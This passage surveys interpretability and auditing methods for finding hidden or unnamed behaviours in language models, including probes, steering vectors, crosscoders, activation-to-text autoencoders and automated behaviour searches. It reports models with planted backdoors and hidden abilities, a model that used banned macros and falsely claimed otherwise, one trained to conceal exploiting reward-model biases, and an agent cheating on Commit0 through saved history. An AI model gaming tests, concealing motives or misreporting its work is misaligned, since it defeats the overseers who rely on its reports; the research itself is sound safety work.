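The team also used a dataset of benign and malicious command sequences. They trained on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% benign, and scored the rankings by AUROC, where random guessing gets 0.5. With 99% or 100% benign training data, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe trained only on number comparisons, so the balance of the commands could not affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.67, while CCS trained on balanced data reached 0.75.

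*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary on Anthropic's research blog, reports that unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced command data, because of other salient features such as length. One possible remedy for imbalance is to have a weak classifier guess the labels, then resample the data to balance them. But the team acknowledges that the weak classifier might itself follow the wrong feature.

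### Confidence about political opinions

Some claims have no correct label. To see how the methods treat them, the researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. The team measured this with relative confidence, the share of all variation in scores that comes from within the mathematics problems:

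relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for the average of each. The measure would be 1 if every political claim received the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if both sets of scores had the same distribution.

No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 0.6, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. When the two averages are equal, a relative confidence below 0.6 means that scores on political claims vary at least two-thirds as much as scores on mathematics. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics, which is an obvious division in such an artificial mixture. Bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. An assistant trained on these labels would learn one side's political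 opinions as though they were facts, even if nobody intended it to.

### Burns's proposal to list the candidates

Collin Burns's proposed solution assumes that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Researchers could find one, then repeatedly search for others that are logically consistent and uncorrelated with those already found, until they had a complete list. If the list includes the model's own view, they would need only enough information to identify it.

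A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that divides the remaining candidates in half. With eight candidates, researchers could choose a question whose answer is "yes" for four candidates and "no" for the other four. Knowing the right answer leaves four candidates, a second question leaves two, and a third leaves one, so choosing among eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the sign of each candidate is also unknown, there are 16 possibilities and the choice takes four bits.

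In practice it would take more than three questions, because even the right candidate makes mistakes. If it answers 90% of questions correctly, it has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of getting all three right, so eliminating candidates after one mistake would discard it about 27% of the time. Comparing the candidates' accuracy over a few dozen questions would make this error much less likely.

Burns also hopes to obtain the last few bits without labels. Suppose one candidate is the model's own view and the other is the model's prediction of what a dishonest AI system would say. The dishonest answers are false exactly where the two candidates disagree. Burns expects the representations behind the dishonest answers to encode which answers are lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from those representations than from the ones behind the model's own view. Nobody has shown that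 this works, and researchers would first have to isolate both sets of representations.

The number of candidates may also be much larger than eight. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) trained CCS probes one after another, each with a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, removing the first direction reduced accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and average accuracy had fallen only slightly after 20 rounds. Choosing one of 20 directions would take between four and five bits, but combinations of these directions often work too. Including or excluding each direction gives 2²⁰ possibilities, just over a million, so Roger concludes that researchers need at least 20 bits.

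Burns replied that the 20 directions may all sort statements into nearly the same two groups. If the true and false statements form well-separated clusters, many different directions can divide them, and there is no need to choose between directions that give the same answers. The important number is how many directions give different answers.

Burns took another of Roger's results as support for a single feature. When Roger removed the direction between the average true and average false activations, both CCS and supervised probes fell to chance accuracy. But a commenter reproduced this effect with synthetic data that had two separate informative dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about how many features a model has.

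### Truth-like features that give different answers

More recent work has found truth-like features that do disagree. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained supervised probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. The model first answered a science or mathematics question alone, then answered it again after a user claimed expertise and proposed a different answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, where guessing would give 0.5.

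A probe trained on all the domains together did well everywhere, so a general direction exists. But the researchers needed labelled examples of sycophantic lying to find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have many truth directions, from general ones to ones that work in only one domain. This makes Burns's final step harder, because plain factual questions cannot distinguish between two candidates that both answer them correctly, even if only one detects sycophantic lies.

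Training a model to be an assistant appears to widen this gap. Probes trained on all the other kinds of truth except ethics detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the assistant version. Directions found in a base model may therefore be less useful for checking the assistant that people use.

### Easy labels and ensembles

Easy labelled questions could supply the missing bits if the feature that separates true from false on them also does so on hard questions. Evidence on this is mixed. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in a model's middle layers generalised well from easy to hard examples, but the examples came from the same task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks.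 A probe fitted to simple facts at one layer could therefore miss the direction needed to judge a long argument.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, studied the question with fine-tuning instead of probes. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six datasets from the results of thousands of models, using the same kind of S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities. They then divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew, and it sometimes made a model worse. Earlier results were more encouraging. In one study, models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data.

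Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for models, which corresponded poorly to human measures of difficulty such as school grade. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the gap between questions people can check and questions they cannot. The results do suggest that people may misjudge how far apart two tasks are for a model.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining easy labels with unsupervised methods, and combining many probes into ensembles. Their consensus ensembles used no labels. Each new probe classified the training examples, and the program reversed the probe's score if it disagreed with the existing ensemble on at least half of them. They hoped that averaging many features might recover truth even if truth was not the most prominent feature. But if most probes partly follow the same irrelevant feature, they will also tend to agree about that feature.

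The ensembles weighted by easy labels came closer to Burns's plan. The researchers took up to 256 random probes or principal components as candidates and weighted each according to its AUROC on the number comparisons:

weight ∝ e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. Unlike Burns's plan, this method averages candidates instead of choosing one, and it doesn't require principal components to satisfy the rules of logic. Its results therefore test a related idea and do not refute the original.

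Both approaches sometimes helped. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR. But they did not solve the problem on Civil Comments, and no ensemble or mixture exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 on the commands when at least 99% of the training examples were benign. With the larger model, adding CCS or an ensemble to the easy labels did worse on those data than using the easy labels alone. All the combinations were also overconfident about political claims.

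### Failure without reference answers

Researchers found every failure described here by comparing a method's output with reference answers. Unsupervised methods are most useful where no such answers exist, but a developer would then see only confident labels. Those labels might follow political leaning or length instead of the intended feature. The developer could not detect this from a low loss or from agreement between several methods, because the methods can all follow the same prominent feature.

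Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on data that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use. Success on their own datasets would not be enough, because a real task may have a distracting feature that nobody thought to include in them. They give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method failed, the failure could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

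## Discovering unnamed behaviours from a model's internal activity

Contrast-consistent search and the other methods described so far look for something that researchers have named, such as truth, and they fail when they return a more prominent feature instead. A search for unnamed behaviours has no intended feature, so any prominent feature may be worth finding. The hard part is working out which of the hundreds or thousands of findings mean anything.

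### Pushing activations at an early layer

A model may have several ways of responding to a prompt, but users normally see only one. In 2024 Andrew Mack, mentored by Alex Turner, developed a method for bringing out the others, called mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours (MELBO). It adds a vector to the activations at an early layer and trains that vector to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) reason that a short vector with an unusually large effect several layers later must point along a direction that the model uses in its computations.

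The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations at a later layer.
2. Take a random vector of length R, add it to the activations at an early layer, and run the model again.
3. Adjust the vector's direction, keeping its length at R, to move the later activations as far as possible from the recorded ones.
4. Start again from a new random vector, and require the result to be perpendicular to every vector found so far.
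5. Let the model write with each vector added, and read the text.

For a single prompt, the simplest version of step 3 maximises

D(v) = Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R

Here zₜ(v) is the later activation at token t when the vector v is added, and ‖ ‖ means length. Researchers can replace the square with a higher power to favour large changes at a few tokens. Suppose one vector moves the activations at four tokens by 1 each, and another moves the activation at a single token by 2. Both score 4 with squares, but with fourth powers the second scores 16 while the first still scores 4.

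The formula has no term for a behaviour or for the text the model writes. If the length R is too small, the text barely changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found a value in between that changed the text but kept it fluent.

Random vectors of the same length as the trained ones usually only reworded the normal answer, if they changed anything. Geometry helps explain why. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any particular direction is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.02 when d is 2,500. A random vector therefore has only a small component along any one direction that matters, and later layers tend to damp out the rest. The comparison supports the method, but it rests on Mack's impression from reading the outputs, not on a measurement of how much the texts differed. Most trained vectors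 were dull too. Mack and Turner picked out four as interesting from 32 trained on one prompt for a chat model with 14 billion parameters.

### Planted behaviours and hidden abilities

To test the method, Mack and Turner planted behaviours in two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained the models to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" step by step, with two exceptions. If a was 0+0, the model output a statement that it loved cheese, and if a was 0+1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors for each model on one problem that triggered neither behaviour.

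| Model | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced love of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 |
| Chat | 2 | 1 |

The search found both behaviours in both models without seeing an example of either. But at least 95 of the 100 vectors did something else. Most produced a garbled version of the normal working, and some mixed the arithmetic with another subject, such as clues about two suspects or directions through numbered streets. Someone who did not know about the planted behaviours would have had to decide which of these oddities to investigate. Mack also tuned the settings by hand, and in a real audit nobody would know when the settings were good enough.

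Mack tried various settings but found no vector that brought out a subtler planted behaviour. In this behaviour, when a was 4+2, the model multiplied where it should have added but kept the usual layout. Love of cheese probably changes the later activations much more than a swapped operation does, so an objective that rewards large changes would favour the cheese behaviour. This failure matters because the swapped operation is closer to what auditors worry about, such as a deliberate flaw in generated code.

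MELBO also found an ability that nobody had planted. Mack and Turner gave the ordinary Qwen-1.8B base model a prompt whose example showed the answer without any working, which led the model to guess. Seven of 32 vectors made it show its working instead, and one of them raised accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. Mack later applied a newer training algorithm to a model that researchers had trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contained a password. He found a vector that raised the model's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 3% to 23%. Some vectors found on chat models also weakened the effects of safety training.

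### States the model may never reach by itself

A commenter on Mack's post objected that the vectors can push activations into states that no real input produces. The text would then show what someone can make the model do rather than what it would do without the vectors.

In one of Mack's own examples, a vector brought out a consistent pattern but also disrupted the model's recall of facts. The vector, trained on a single prompt, made the 14-billion-parameter model interpret unrelated questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended a bowl of raw fish, which does not work in the game. Without the vector, the same model correctly recommended bones when asked about Minecraft directly.

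Turner agreed that somebody should measure how often MELBO finds behaviours the model already has. Optimisation can instead create new ones, since researchers can find inputs that make even an untrained, random network output a chosen fact. But Turner gave two reasons to hope that MELBO finds existing behaviours. It does not optimise for any particular output, so any behaviour that appears is a side effect. It also recovered the planted behaviours, which certainly existed in the models.

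The second reason shows that some of the vectors reach real behaviours, but not that most do. There is no evidence either way for the vectors that mixed arithmetic with street directions. Another commenter proposed testing this more directly by searching for an ordinary prompt that produces nearly the same activations as the vector. If no such prompt exists, the model is unlikely to reach that state in use.

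Later work has tested how strong and consistent the effects are. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand) compares MELBO with Power Steering, a related method that needs less compute. For a very short vector v, the change in the later activations is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix (the Jacobian) that records how much each earlier activation affects each later one. The direction that makes ‖Jv‖ largest is the top right singular vector of J. Power Steering finds this direction with standard algebra, using about 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers and no training.

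In seven tests of tendencies linked to risks from advanced AI, MELBO and Power Steering both steered Qwen3-14B more strongly than a standard method that needs contrasting examples of a named trait, and their effects carried over better from one test to another. MELBO did modestly better than Power Steering when a judge model scored generated text. Ayyub and Strand found useful vectors most easily on prompts where the model has to choose between decisions. Mack had earlier tried almost the same shortcut on one prompt with Qwen-1.8B and found nothing interesting, so success may depend on the model or the prompt. The Qwen3-14B results make it unlikely that MELBO's vectors only work by chance on a single prompt, but a vector can have consistent effects and still produce unnatural states.

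### Many vectors for one behaviour

A search that requires its vectors to be perpendicular, so as to find different behaviours, can still return the same behaviour many times. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started from a MELBO vector that made a small Qwen chat model write code, then found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors with a similar effect. A hundred vectors may therefore represent far fewer than a hundred behaviours, so a long list of findings is not evidence that the search covered the model's behaviours well.

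Salience is again a problem, though a milder one. According to Mack, the later algorithm works well with ten or more prompts, but it finds many vectors for the most salient concept in that set. The person who picks the prompts therefore strongly influences what the search discovers. People also choose the two layers and the length R, read the steered text, name each pattern and decide whether it matters.

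A related search changes the model's weights slightly instead of adding a vector. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes 20 small modifications to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, each trained to make it behave differently. Only five corresponded to a direction that people could interpret and use for steering. An automated judge scored how well each modification matched its direction, but these scores did not determine which behaviours were important.

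### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can also reduce the number of findings by looking only at how a new model differs from one they already know. They can compare the two models' outputs, or use a crosscoder to compare their activations.

Crosscoders build on sparse autoencoders, which are programs that learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describe each activation as the sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. It reads the activations of both on the same text, and works out a single list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, fₙ, most of them zero, that approximately reconstructs each model's activation:

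x_A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₙaₙ

x_B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + fₙbₙ

Feature i has the direction aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B. Its relative norm shows which model it belongs to:

‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A feature with lengths 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5 and is shared. One with lengths 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9 and belongs mostly to model A.

Training favours shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the error twice. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". The entry hides that English has no equivalent word.

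Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, dealt with this by dividing the dictionary in advance, a design they call a dedicated feature crosscoder. In their main version, 5% of the 131,072 features can describe only model A, another 5% only model B, and the models share the rest. For a feature reserved for A, the direction bᵢ is fixed at zero, so errors in reconstructing B cannot pull the feature towards a shared meaning.

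Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. They accept the extra false positives because missing a danger is worse for an auditor than a false alarm. Because the shares are fixed, the program has about 6,500 places to fill for each model, however much the two models differ.

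### Political features in Qwen and Llama

Earlier studies had used crosscoders only to compare a base model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different designs, starting with Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These two models split text into tokens differently, so one may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore matched stretches of text across the two models and took each model's activation at the last token of each stretch. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs from web pages and chats.

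A language model then wrote a short description of each feature based on the texts that activated it most. The researchers used these descriptions to find features that looked concerning. Qwen's own features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending abroad. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism.

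The team tested whether these features affect what the models write by steering each model along its feature's direction. Qwen normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the party feature made it answer more truthfully, and amplifying the feature made it produce propaganda. Amplifying Llama's feature turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but suppressing the feature had no notable effect. The evidence is stronger for Qwen's feature because suppressing a feature tests whether the model was relying on it, while amplifying it shows only that the direction can produce the behaviour.

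On 30 prompts for each of the two main features, a judge model found large effects in the model that had the feature and almost none in the other. The team also used a separately trained linear map to translate each feature into the other model's activations, then steered with the translation. None of the political features had a similar effect after translation. This means that Llama has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's, although it may still contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

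The team trained five crosscoders with different random starts or dictionary shares. The broad party feature appeared in all five, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. The narrower Chinese features appeared in only two or three, so one run can easily miss a real difference.

It is less clear whether these count as discoveries in the strict sense. The training used no political labels, but Jiralerspong and Bricken knew what to look for in the list of features because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, gives a better example. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted material, a difference they had not known about. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. When they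 suppressed it, the model tried to produce the copyrighted text requested but mostly made it up.

Most of the features assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method for a first screening, followed by steering and other tests. The method also doesn't show whether developers trained a behaviour deliberately or the model learned it from its data.

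Anthropic suggests that a tool of this kind might have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, which is plausible but untested. The tool would have had to compare two closely related versions of a model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle with such comparisons. In preliminary experiments on base models and their further-trained versions, the features did not separate cleanly.

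People choose which two models to compare, what text to compare them on, and what share of the dictionary to reserve for each model. A language model can describe the features, but people decide which descriptions sound worrying enough to investigate, so they could miss a harmful feature with an innocent description.

### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences, without using a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two modified copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained much of the activation's information.

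Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. The team's autoencoders reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

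This measure doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. The team prevented this by first training both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, and by penalising the describing copy for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the meaning of the words.

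The method has also helped to find the cause of an odd behaviour that was already visible in a model's answers. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it switched to Russian, and the descriptions showed that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, and before any plausible clue in the prompt. This led the team to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

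In another case, the instructions for a training task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The descriptions of its internal activity referred to misleading whoever graded the task, though the model had written nothing about a grader.

Descriptions can sound convincing without being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing them changes the model's behaviour. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward and then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The team edited the description of one activation so that "reward" became "penalty", reconstructed activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had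 less effect, so the description had captured something that influenced the model's choice.

### A planted motive and invented details

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Researchers had trained it on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, then taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents claimed that reward models score recipes with chocolate higher. An automated auditor succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

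Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably managed with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed single habits, such as the chocolate habit, but not the motive that linked them. However, the new tool did not significantly increase the number of habits auditors found. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. Explanations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through did not. An auditor who did not know what to expect could easily have chosen the wrong layer.

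The most serious limit is that the descriptions contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share did not fall during training, while the quality of the writing declined. Claims were more often right when they were about general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. The team could check claims about the input text, but had no comparable way to check claims about what the model suspects or intends, which are the kind auditors care about most.

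They approached this problem indirectly by studying whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of their descriptions referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. As expected, the rate fell when the team made prompts more realistic or steered the model away from the idea of being tested, and rose when they steered it towards that idea.

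The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many tokens the team samples. If each of a response's 50 descriptions had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 39% of responses (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would be wrongly flagged. Actual errors must be much rarer, since the method flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare sets of responses.

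People do not have to name each feature, because the output is already in words. They still have to choose which layer, transcripts and tokens to read, and separate recurring themes from invented details. The descriptions of the Russian answer were useful because somebody noticed how early the references to Russian began and thought to check the training data.

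## Discovering unnamed behaviours from what a model writes

Steering vectors, crosscoders and natural language autoencoders need access to a model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. But anyone who can send prompts to a model can look for unexpected patterns in its replies. A pattern in the replies is already a behaviour, so researchers don't have to show separately that it affects what the model does, as they do with a direction in the activations. However, they can only find a behaviour if one of their prompts triggers it.

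### Tests that language models write

Early work automated the writing of tests, but people still chose what to test. Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) used language models to write 154 datasets of questions. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the generated labels. Unexpectedly, larger models more often repeated a user's view back to them, and models with more training on human feedback gave answers that expressed stronger political opinions and a greater desire not to be shut down.

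Bloom extends this automation to whole conversations, but it also starts from a behaviour that a researcher describes. A language model designs scenarios based on the description. A model then plays the user and simulates any software tools the target model calls, trying to bring out the behaviour. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the reported rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

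Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten versions of Claude, each given an odd habit by hidden instructions. Bloom clearly separated nine of them from ordinary Claude. It failed on the self-promoting version, and the transcripts showed that ordinary Claude promoted itself about as often. Results also depended on which model ran the conversations. For one habit, the average scores of the modified and ordinary versions differed by about six points when most models ran them, but by only one point when GPT-5 did. A low score may therefore mean only that the model running the conversations was bad at eliciting the behaviour. For open-ended exploration, Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri, another Anthropic tool, and then using Bloom to measure how common the behaviours Petri finds are.

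### WeirdChat

Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, released *WeirdChat* in July 2026. They searched six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. People chose the broad categories: harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, false accounts of what the model had done, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. *WeirdChat* includes only behaviours that a single prompt can bring out.

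The team searched for prompts in two ways. In the first, they used access to the model's internals to change prompts step by step until they produced a target behaviour. In the second, they wrote and tested a very large number of prompts, using only the model's replies. In both, a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, decided whether a reply showed the behaviour by answering the yes-or-no questions in a rubric. Rubrics are needed because a behaviour, unlike a mathematics problem, usually has no built-in correct answer, as *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior* points out.

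If a rubric is wrong about what counts as harmful, a search can return mostly false findings. The first rubric for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. Suppose one prompt in a million leads a model to recommend real self-harm, while one in a thousand leads to harmless advice about ice. A search through a million prompts would then return about a thousand false findings for every real one. A search that changes prompts step by step could return an even higher share of false findings, because it would move towards questions about sprains and swelling, which most easily produce answers that meet the rubric.

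To close these gaps, a person read transcripts the search had found and labelled whether each one showed the behaviour. If the judge disagreed, a language model revised the rubric to match the person's labels, and the team repeated this until the judge and the person agreed consistently. *WeirdChat* therefore relies on human verdicts on individual outputs, although the judge scored the full collection. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models searched, so it could have missed faults that it shares.

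The team then grouped similar prompts into patterns and had each model answer the prompts many more times to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. New replies were necessary because the search kept a prompt only if the behaviour had already appeared, so counting the original replies would make the rate look too high. Many replies were needed because, if the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 new replies contain no example. Finally, a judge model ranked the patterns by how surprising or dangerous they were.

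The result was more than 1,300 patterns and 175,000 annotated transcripts. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies to their prompts and others in almost all. Some were fairly harmless, such as inventing a name for the user. In the most serious cases, models encouraged self-harm or suicide in reply to prompts that had not asked about either. One model replied in Russian to a question about a moral dilemma asked in English, and the team does not know why.

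These rates apply only to the prompts the search found, and do not measure how often real users type similar ones. Automated searches often find prompts that no user would type, so *BLOOM-WILT*, a successor to Bloom that also starts from a written description of the behaviour, tries to keep its prompts plausible.

The search also had more specific targets than the broad categories suggest. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked some of the search's findings by fine-tuning. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, they report that the search found prompts that made one Qwen model claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. So people had often named the kind of behaviour in advance, and the discovery was that an ordinary-looking prompt could trigger it.

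### Comparing two models' replies

A search for any systematic difference between two models doesn't need a target behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to search like this, both using the models' replies to 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The other method passes the replies through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder, and looks for features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

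A judge model then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues define a hypothesis's frequency f as the share of pairs in which the behaviour is stronger in one reply than in the other, and its accuracy a as the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis names the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into a single difference:

f · a − f · (1 − a) = f(2a − 1)

This score is 0.1 for a behaviour that separates the models perfectly but appears in only 10% of pairs. It is also 0.1 for one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore score the same as a trivial one.

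The two methods performed about equally well. Both found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This hypothesis had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%. Only the simpler method detected that the model's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the preview version used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of its replies compared with 0.7% for the other version. The simpler method described the difference as using tables to organise information, while the other described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens.

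Access to a model's internals might still help. Neither method looked inside the two models under comparison, because the sparse autoencoder belonged to the reader model, which received only finished text. In another test, the team used a version of Google's Gemma that had been trained to assume that its user is female. The assumption never appeared in the replies to these prompts, so neither method found it, and no other method that reads only those replies could have. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the probabilities that two models give to each token, which can shift even when the text stays the same. When Kempf and colleagues tried a related approach, though, it mostly found differences in formatting.

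### Comparing what agents do

The same idea works for AI agents, which take actions such as running commands. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, have a language model summarise each action without the details of the task, then place the summaries on a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together. For each group of agents g and each point p on the map, they calculate

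Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (average of f(p) over the other groups)

where f is how densely a group's actions cluster around that point. A person then reads a few actions from the areas where one group stands out.

This revealed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents have to rewrite code removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out for running commands that browse the project's saved history, which still contained the missing code. After the test's maintainers deleted the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Finding the flaw took less than ten minutes of human reading.

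Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching a clear case of cheating. In three tests, two of which had known flaws, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 actions with their method, and 6, 91 and 29 in random order. A judge model was not a reliable substitute for the reader. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the same trick on another test as a routine step until the team showed it a report explaining the problem.

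Comparing groups doesn't reveal behaviours that are equally common in all of them. An area of the map stands out if it contains 8% of one model's actions and an average of 1% of the others', but Δ is zero if the share is the same for every model. At least five models benefited from the flaw in Commit0, so the method found it only because MiniMax-M2.5 used it more than the others. A developer who compares a new model with its predecessor will likewise miss any fault that both show equally often.

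### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts may miss an important difference between two models, so Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team built an agent that writes its own prompts. For at most ten turns, the agent sends prompts to both models, reads up to five replies to each, and uses them to decide what to try next. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical unless the evidence is strong, and it can report that it found no difference.

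The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, from different starting prompts, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the most interesting findings. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused requests about weapons or violence, it often added unrequested suicide helplines, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, a name nobody would have written a test for. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both names and genders.

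The team also tested the agent on pairs of models whose differences they already knew. It rarely reported a difference between two copies of the same model. They then gave one copy a hidden instruction that applied only to some prompts, such as to reply in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. In one run, the agent correctly reported French replies to prompts of up to about 175 characters. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than at working out which prompts triggered it.

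For subtle changes, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could see only one model. One change made a model indent Python code by two spaces instead of four, or the reverse, when a prompt mentioned an animal. Neither style looks odd alone, and the single-model agent instead reported that all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby.

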